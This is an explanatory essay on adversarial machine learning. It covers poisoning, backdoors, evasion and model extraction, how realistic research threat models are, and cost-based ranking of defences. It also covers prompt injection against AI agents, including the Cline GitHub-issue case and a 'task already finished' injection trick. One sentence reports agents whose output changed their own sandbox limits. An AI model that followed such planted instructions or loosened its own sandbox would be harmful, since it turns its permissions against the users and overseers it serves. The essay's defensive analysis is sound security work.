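Many papers give the attacker a copy of the model or thousands of free queries, partly because of what researchers can get hold of and partly because security has a tradition of testing against the strongest opponent.

### What researchers study

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 of which considered only deep learning. About 63% of the 88 ran tests on images, while only 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. The team attributes these patterns largely to practical obstacles. Companies rarely open their systems to researchers, and realistic imitations are hard to build, so most papers attack a single model in isolation.

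A newer count shows that much of this work stays in the laboratory. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched more than 600,000 papers from ten years for defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Software picked out 1,652 candidates, which the team narrowed by hand to 211 clearly different defences with public code. They got the code from 46 papers to run. Most of the rest failed because of outdated software or missing instructions, which doesn't mean that the defences were wrong.

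### What practitioners let outsiders do

Grosse and colleagues used their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners to check the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks. Two target privacy. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker uses the model's weights to work out general properties of that data.

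| Attack | Common assumption in papers | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | 6.6% let outsiders access the training data |
| Backdoors | The attacker alters 10–30% of the data (20 of 32 papers) and can usually submit inputs later | 4.7% allow access to both |
| Evasion | 100–1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers on black-box attacks) | 4.8% set a limit in that range, about 16% a lower one, and about 16% none |
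| Model extraction | 100–100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 12.2% set a limit in that range |
| Membership inference | The attacker submits inputs and sees the outputs | 37.3% allow both |
| Attribute inference | The attacker has the weights | 4.8% give outsiders the weights |

About a fifth of the participants left the questions about queries and public data blank, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. Each attack was possible in some projects, but Grosse's team concludes that papers often assume too strong an attacker.

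The query ranges overstate the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. In the survey, about 24% of the systems accept more than 1,000 queries and about 45% accept any at all. Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to a few dozen would therefore not quite double the number of systems it could be used against.

The poisoning figures also leave out indirect poisoning through public data. About 42% of participants who kept their training data closed drew some of it from public sources, where an outsider might plant material. An outsider is unlikely to control 10% of a large public source, but the experiment with 250 poisoned documents suggests that a tiny share can be enough for some backdoors.

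Researchers pay little attention to other common situations. About one system in ten showed outsiders its outputs but didn't accept their inputs. Few papers study copying a model under those conditions, although the companies that bought other people's chatbot transcripts did something very similar. More than half of the participants worked with at most 1,000 features per input, far fewer than a photograph has, so an attacker usually has fewer small changes to combine.

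Practitioners who knew more about AI security did not report giving outsiders less access. Access may instead depend on what the company sells, in which case a new product could expose a model to attacks that were previously impossible.

### Tiny changes and knocked-over signs

Critics had questioned the usual assumptions years before the survey. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer of Google and four co-authors, examined more than 50 papers on defences. Nearly all of them assumed that the attacker receives a random example, may change it only slightly, and has to make the model misjudge it.

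Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change, and couldn't find one. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can visibly crop the picture, because the viewers want the stream to stay up. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works from every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Evtimov and colleagues also found it unclear how the standard rules apply to deployed vision models.

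An attacker may not even have to alter an input. If a model misclassifies 5% of ordinary examples, someone who submits 20 different ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one misclassified. Many of the defences under review made models less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Gilmer's team also tried crude changes on what was then the best defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts to fool it with small changes to the pixels. When the team drew lines across the digits at random angles, they found an error after a median of six queries. The defence's developers had never claimed it would protect against lines, but a real attacker would have no reason to stay within the limits the developers chose.

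Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that the solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions didn't seem to. But the scoring was convenient, since researchers could download a public set of pictures, train a model and compare their result with last year's. Gilmer's team attribute much of the follow-up work to this ease of measurement.

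Convenience also affects research on transfer attacks. Researchers mostly give the attacker and the defender the same dataset, which avoids the question of what data the attacker should train a substitute model on. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, faced that question when they tried to attack large companies' services. They collected separate sets of pictures from Google and Bing for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They then ran 13,000 tests, including ones where the attacker's and defender's data, mix of classes or type of model differed. All three kinds of mismatch weakened the attacks, while simple ways of obscuring the picture worked well as attacks.

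Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the critique. He considered it more important how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error than how many errors a model makes on random examples. He wanted developers to weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack, according to how often they expect an attacker. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by a and raises accuracy under attack by b, it makes fewer errors overall when attackers send more than this share of the inputs:

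a / (a + b)

A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 5 percentage points and raises it on attackers' inputs by 45 is worthwhile if more than 10% of inputs come from attackers. Goodfellow gave a real example in which the break-even point was 7.1%. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so a developer who considers one missed attack worse than several false alarms would find the defence worthwhile at a lower percentage. It also requires an estimate of how often attackers use the method, which can't be obtained from the public record.

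### Reasons to assume the worst

Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. They do this because designs leak and anyone can buy a product and take it apart, as Skylight did with Cylance's scanner. The method behind Gmail's keyed defence is likewise public, and only the key is secret.

This principle rules out defences that fail once an attacker learns how they work, but it doesn't require every defender to plan for an attacker who has the model's weights. A limit on queries can be a sound defence even if everyone knows about it. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

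A computed attack can also help a defender prepare for attackers who only guess. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 1,000 features, random changes barely moved the score, so a defender who tested only those might believe that the malicious input could never get through. Testing a change computed from the gradient would show that it can. The gradient also proves that no change within the same limit can shift the score by more than 2, so the classifier will catch an input that scores 2.5 whatever method the attacker uses.

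This guarantee covers only changes within the limit, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who knocks over a sign. It is also harder to obtain for neural networks, where a gradient-based attack may miss the most damaging change. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the network is safe.

Researchers have often drawn the wrong conclusion from failed attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which left much of the underlying weakness in place.

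For example, suppose software rounds each pixel value before the model receives it. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it fails, even though slightly larger changes can still fool the model. Athalye's team handled such obstacles by using an approximate gradient, then checked each result on the complete, defended model.

They broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and broke the other partially, reducing it to 55%. The two defences that didn't interfere with the gradient both used adversarial training, and kept 47% and 15% accuracy in tests with different limits on the attack. Carlini and colleagues count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later proved ineffective.

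Comparing a white-box attack with weaker attacks can expose a faulty test. If random changes succeed where the white-box attack fails, the white-box attack is faulty, because an attacker with full access could have made the random changes too. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a defence's developer has to show that there is no way past it, because an attacker needs only one.

Researchers can also argue that they have to find attacks before criminals do, but the cases only partly support this. Less than a month after Adnan Khan reported the flaw in Cline's agent, someone used a copy of his test against the real project. This shows that defenders may have little time to respond and that a demonstration can help an attacker. By contrast, no criminal is known to have used gradient-based evasion against a deployed detector since Biggio's group presented it in 2013.

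### Language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field has moved on to language models without solving its older, simpler problems, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, have broken many published defences.

Researchers can define a successful attack on an image classifier exactly. For example, the model has to give the wrong label when no pixel value has changed by more than 8/255. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer from a language model, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing every harmful answer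 that the judge misses.

Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, and someone with an open model can change the weights too. Gradient-based search works poorly over so many possibilities. People still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, according to Rando and colleagues, and the contest that Nasr's team ran supports this. A failed gradient-based attack on a chatbot is therefore very weak evidence that a patient person would fail too.

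Tests are also hard to repeat, because companies update their models without announcing it. Rando's team accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think that protection against the worst attacks has barely improved. They also worry that companies increasingly rely on complicated, partly secret layers of defence. These layers have protected users but make it hard for outsiders to check how secure a product is.

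Rando and colleagues discuss the view that this change is an improvement because researchers have finally given up toy problems for real ones, roughly as Gilmer's team had asked. They respond that a paper should state whether it studies a real security problem or tries to advance scientific understanding. They accept loose definitions in work on real security if the possible harm is clear and immediate. For scientific work, they recommend narrow problems that researchers can measure exactly, like the earlier problem of small changes to pictures.

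### A measuring tool or a forecast

Researchers can use a gradient-based attack to measure a model's weakness or to predict what attackers will do. The worst-case argument and the many broken defences support the first use, even if no real attacker ever used gradients. The support is weaker for language models, because gradient-based methods often fail to find the strongest attacks.

Researchers also measure robustness to strong attackers for reasons other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an enormous gap between people and machines. A model that does better than people on ordinary inputs can do no better than random guessing when an adversary alters them. Closing that gap would be progress in machine learning even if nobody wanted to attack the model.

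Forecasting which attacks are likely requires evidence about attackers' access, the money and effort an attack takes, and the alternatives. The argument against secrecy supports assuming that an attacker may know how a system works, but not that the attacker will compute anything. Staying ahead of criminals does require a forecast, because researchers can't study every possible attack and must decide which are likely enough to matter. Grosse's survey helps by showing where attackers could get the access they need, although they may still prefer a method that takes less money or effort.

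The two uses can lead to different conclusions about the same attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* calls gradient-based attacks a powerful research tool but considers them impractical against real intrusion detectors, and these views are consistent. A paper that breaks a model in the laboratory and then warns of an imminent threat also needs evidence about real attackers.

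### When an AI agent does the work

The forecast could change if AI systems made computed attacks easy to carry out. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break defences without human help. They used 51 implementations of image defences from real research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises. An agent succeeded if it reduced a model's accuracy to less than half its original level.

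| Model behind the agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At the highest price, trying all 75 would have cost about $280, far less than a specialist would charge.

Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent couldn't get 20 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an outdated version of a common software library. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so these scores don't show what current agents can do.

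Cheap labour would change the result of the attack-cost rule. In the invented spam example, the specialist's $2,000 tool lost money on a single campaign, while rewording by hand made a profit of $80. If an agent could build the same tool for $20, that campaign would make $430. But AI also makes guessing cheaper. An agent can reword messages, and the search that Nasr's team used against language-model defences improved its attempts without gradients. A computed attack would still have to work better than automated guessing.

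Unlike many attackers, the agents in the benchmark also had the defence's code and could check their results on the defended model. An agent attacking Facebook's filters would still need accounts and would get unreliable feedback. A quarter of the practitioners in Grosse's survey gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. An agent could train a substitute for such a system, but it would face the same mismatches that weakened the attacks in Alecci and colleagues' tests. Cheap agents are more likely to matter first where the weights are already available, as with Magika or Cylance's scanner, because attackers there mainly lack the skill and time to use them.

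## Which defences to put first

No company can afford every protection, and the public record doesn't show how often anyone computes an attack. Defenders can still compare measures by what each one saves. For any kind of attack, the expected loss over a year is

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

and the value of a measure is

value = expected loss avoided / cost of the measure

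A company should count the staff time a defence takes and the harm it does to ordinary users, such as blocking legitimate payments, against its benefits. It should adopt the defence with the highest value first and then recalculate the value of the others, because defences overlap.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a payment company uses a model to block fraud. Crude attackers make 50,000 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time. Other attackers make 100 computed attempts and succeed 80% of the time. Each success costs the company $100, so it loses $500,000 a year to crude attacks and $8,000 to computed ones. It considers three measures:

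- Adversarial training costs $100,000 a year. It lowers the success rate of computed attacks to 20% and doesn't affect crude ones.
- Limits on queries and accounts cost $50,000. They halve the number of crude attempts but prevent only 10% of the computed ones, because those attackers do most of their work on a model of their own.
- Human review costs $150,000. Reviewers catch 60% of the crude attacks that would have succeeded and 25% of the computed ones.

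| Measure | Loss avoided | Per dollar spent | Loss avoided if a computed success costs $20,000 | Per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $6,000 | $0.06 | $1,200,000 | $12.00 |
| Limits on queries and accounts | $250,800 | $5.02 | $410,000 | $8.20 |
| Human review | $302,000 | $2.01 | $700,000 | $4.67 |

If each successful attack does $100 of damage, the company should start with the limits. Once they are in place, human review would save $151,800, barely more than it costs, because the limits would have stopped many of the attacks that reviewers would have caught. Adversarial training would cost more than it saves.

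The last two columns change only the damage from each successful computed attack, raising it to $20,000 on the assumption that attackers now use these attacks for large transfers. Adversarial training then moves from last place to first. It overtakes the limits once the damage exceeds about $11,400. A company that can't estimate the damage precisely may still know whether it is above or below that figure.

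The number of attempts is harder to estimate. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand. If 3,000 randomly chosen approved payments contain no fraud, the company can be 95% confident that fraud makes up less than about 0.1% of approvals. Reviewers only have to recognise the fraud; they don't need to work out how the attacker fooled the model. But 0.1% of 10 million payments is 10,000, so the sample can't rule out a hundred very expensive attacks.

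### The case against robust models

Raff's team argue that most applications don't immediately need a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily subvert. They think companies can usually reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model. They first released their paper in 2023 and published it in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics.

They support this with a break-even calculation. If the ordinary model has accuracy A and the robust version loses z, the robust version makes fewer errors only when attacks make up more than this share of all inputs:

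p = z / A

For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, Goodfellow's break-even share implies that a robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well overall. This holds if every attack fools the ordinary model and the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. Both assumptions favour the robust model.

The Gmail study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, provides recent figures for the formula. Adversarial training against ten changed bytes lowered accuracy by two percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if more than 2% of files were computed attacks. For 15 bytes, the break-even share is above 9%. The true break-even shares are higher, because attacks almost always succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered.

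The calculation gives all errors equal weight, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share for the ten-byte version falls from 2% to about 0.02%, or roughly one file in 5,000.

Adversarial training also takes more computing. Raff's team estimated 100 to more than 1,000 times as much as ordinary training, but they cite a paper from 2018, and the multiple depends on the attack. If the software takes ten gradient steps to attack each example and one to learn from it, training takes about 11 times as long. Google's method needed more than that per changed byte, because it also tried candidate values. A company has to repeat the extra computing every time it retrains its model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes most defences against gradient-based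 attacks on network intrusion detectors as expensive, with a low return.

Raff and colleagues' alternatives include requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules that are hard to get around, and retraining often enough that old attacks stop working. To protect against poisoning, they suggest digitally signing each training example and its label, so that the company notices if anyone alters either one later. They point out that the US standards institute NIST already has guidance on managing the keys. But a signature doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned when it arrived, so a Nightshade picture of a dog captioned "dog" would get a valid signature.

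### Testing the claim on two cases

Raff's team apply their advice to eight published cases, including the Chinese tax fraud. In that case, they would have used fingerprints instead of the face check or alongside it. Their preferred option was to have people register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing. This would have stopped the attack that was actually carried out, because a stolen photo doesn't contain the key.

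The case supports redesigning the system, but it is weak evidence that design can replace robustness, because the fraudsters never attacked the model's mathematics. The redesign also has drawbacks that the paper doesn't quantify. People would have to travel to an office, and criminals could still trick them into using their keys, much as the Changsha fraudsters persuaded victims to install remote-control apps. Fingerprints are weaker protection if the reading passes through a phone the attacker controls.

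The other case is Skylight's attack on Cylance, which used harmless text to make malicious files look safe. Raff and colleagues concede that robust machine learning is one of the few workable options here, because anyone could buy the product and study it.

Ordinary adversarial training might not have been enough, since it protects against the kinds of change the developer has thought of. Raff's team cite research on a more suitable kind of robust model, some of which Raff co-wrote. In its simplest form, the model adds up evidence of malice and can't subtract anything:

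score = w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n, with every weight w ≥ 0

If each x records the presence of some content, adding text to a file can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. This holds whether the attacker computed the text or copied it from a video game. However, signs of legitimate software can't lower a file's score either, which will cause some false alarms. An attacker can still remove or encrypt suspicious content.

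The two cases therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Design is often enough when the company controls access to the model, but much less likely to be enough when customers have a copy. Some of the paper's general ratings also look too optimistic. It calls model theft unrealistic because building a model would be easier than stealing one, but several Chinese developers have allegedly found it worthwhile to collect millions of Claude's answers.

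### Counting labour on both sides

Apruzzese and colleagues want papers to cover every component of a system. They point out that an attacker who has a model's weights may know nothing about the preprocessing, and would then have only limited knowledge of the system.

They recommend estimating costs for both sides in a fixed order. The defender first compares the attacker's likely gain with the attacker's cost to judge how likely the attack is, then combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and only then considers what a countermeasure costs. The attacker's gain and the defender's damage need separate estimates because a fraudster may make a few dollars from an attack that costs the victim thousands.

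These estimates should include labour, and Apruzzese's team suggest approximating how long an attack took to write from the history of changes to its code. In the 2021 phishing contest, the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished within 12 days. The two winners finished after 42 days, or up to 84 person-days, although they deliberately waited to see how others did. The fourth-placed team used a program to send its 9,982 queries, which probably took little human effort. A defence that only makes attackers send more queries might therefore add very little to that team's work.

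A measure that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, such as Facebook's layers or Gmail's secret key, can still rank first under the defender's rule. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in such measures, but a company shouldn't assume they stop every attacker. They cite research on privacy attacks in which attackers with limited knowledge did almost as well as those with full knowledge.

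### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent that reads hidden instructions causes harm only if it follows them and the system lets the resulting action through:

chance of harm = chance the agent follows the text × chance the system allows the action

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plain injection works 2% of the time and a computed one 90%. If the agent has no way to send money, neither can make it send any, so the quality of the injection doesn't matter. If a person must confirm each payment and wrongly approves 5% of the malicious ones, the chances of harm are 0.1% and 4.5%. Confirmation reduces both chances by the same factor, so the computed injection is still more likely to succeed.

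The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this approach. In a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, NCSC technical director David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. Because developers can't fully prevent this in a language model, David C advises them to restrict the model's actions with ordinary software that doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

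One simple rule is that an agent reading someone's text should have no more permissions than that person. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue for Cline's agent to read. A stranger would not have had permission to run commands on the project's machine, so under this rule the agent would not have had it either.

Developers can also keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. David C cites a 2025 design from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which works roughly as follows:

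1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the invoice, then pay the amount on it".
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks whether each piece of data may go where the plan sends it.

Text hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, no matter how the attacker produced the text. It could still make the second model return the wrong amount, so a large payment needs a further check. The design is also less suitable for tasks where the agent has to choose its next step based on what it reads.

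Blocking known phrases is much weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. David C also recommends logging an agent's tool use and investigating failed calls, since attackers usually have to refine an injection and may leave traces as they do.

The NCSC later advised giving agents only the access they need, for the shortest time necessary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and use them only for low-risk tasks.

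OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for a security company. Fogel discussed Meta's rule that an agent working without human approval may have at most two of these: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Fogel considers the rule useful but incomplete, because some attacks need only two.

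Fogel also warned that controls designed for people can fail with agents. Lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. In other cases, an agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox. Developers therefore have to set permissions somewhere the agent can't write to, and consider what someone could do by combining the permitted actions.

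### More attacks, weaker training

Developers also train agents to ignore injections. They usually run an automated attacker against the agent, keep every injection that works and train the agent on the collection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence.

They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. On Llama-8B, PISmith's lead was much smaller. The team then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by imitation of correct behaviour and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Finally, they tried three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked:

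| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Agents trained on the larger collection of injections were easier to hijack than those trained on fewer in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is more than two tasks. This doesn't mean that training made them worse than no training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are not typical of everyday use.

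The likely explanation is that the tool repeats itself. Once it finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it is rewarded for rewording that trick. Suppose there are ten tricks and training protects against each one it covers. An agent trained on seven thousand versions of two tricks is still vulnerable to the other eight, while one trained on a few hundred examples spread over eight tricks is vulnerable to only two.

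He's team therefore built a tool that sorts injections by trick and pays an extra reward of

success × (1 − how well known tricks explain the injection)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, and an injection is rewarded only if it succeeds and is not an exact copy of a known trick. The team combined this reward with a training method that also rewards finishing the user's task. After this training, attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The measure of variety is uncertain because a language model judged how new each trick was.

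This kind of training can also make agents less useful. With the standard methods, Llama-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 62% to between 49% and 61%. With the new method, Qwen3-4B's rate rose to 65%.

Stronger automated attackers may make it easier to get a variety of attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that did substantially better than human testers on a set of injection tasks, whereas people had done best in the contest that Nasr's team reported in 2025. The attacker's developers also found its attacks very diverse, though they judged this by reading them.

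### Where robustness deserves money now

Published models need protection first, because anyone can test an attack on them without being noticed. This includes models inside products that customers install. The easiest protection may be to deploy a different version from the public one, as Gmail now does, rather than to make the public version robust.

Defending against even rare attacks can also be worth the cost when a single failure would do enough damage. This applies to fraud checks on large payments, such as the $20,000 transfers in the example, and to a car's vision system. But defending the vision system doesn't help if someone knocks a sign over, so the car also needs maps or other ways to detect the danger.

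Reusable attacks deserve attention because the attacker can spread the cost over many uses. A tool that costs $20,000 to develop costs $2 per use if it works 10,000 times. The number of attempts a defender should expect can then rise from almost none to thousands within days. Varying the model between customers, or changing it frequently, makes an attack less reusable and may be cheaper than making every copy robust.

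State attackers matter because they may pursue a target that offers no profit and can try many methods at once. Raff's team recommend robust models for high-risk uses in governments and their suppliers, in banks, and in companies whose models are built into other companies' products. Even there, a robust model helps little if the attacker can get in with a stolen password.

### Yesterday's attacks and tomorrow's

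A company that ranks defences by past losses may always be unprepared for new attacks. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand attacks that don't exist yet. Raff and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that if companies fix everything else, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so robustness belongs in long-term plans. As a warning, David C notes that developers built databases into websites for years before most of them protected against injected commands, and a decade of break-ins followed.

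Adversarial training, too, prepares for known attacks, so money spent on it today may not protect against a new method. Google's version failed once attackers changed more bytes than it had trained for, and training on thousands of similar injections left models vulnerable to other tricks. Limits on an agent's permissions are a better investment against unknown attacks because they don't depend on recognising the attack. They are also easier to build in at the start than to add later, which addresses the warning about databases.

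A company can also apply the defender's rule without relying on last year's figures. It can test its own systems with computed attacks, estimate how much a successful attack would cost it, and update the ranking whenever attacks become cheaper, as AI may soon make them. To prepare to react quickly, it can keep the inputs it would need to investigate an attack and practise replacing a model.

A company can't always respond quickly to an attack. It can tighten a limit on accounts in an afternoon, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and replacing the vision model in a million cars could take months. It has to make such models robust before anyone has recorded an attack.
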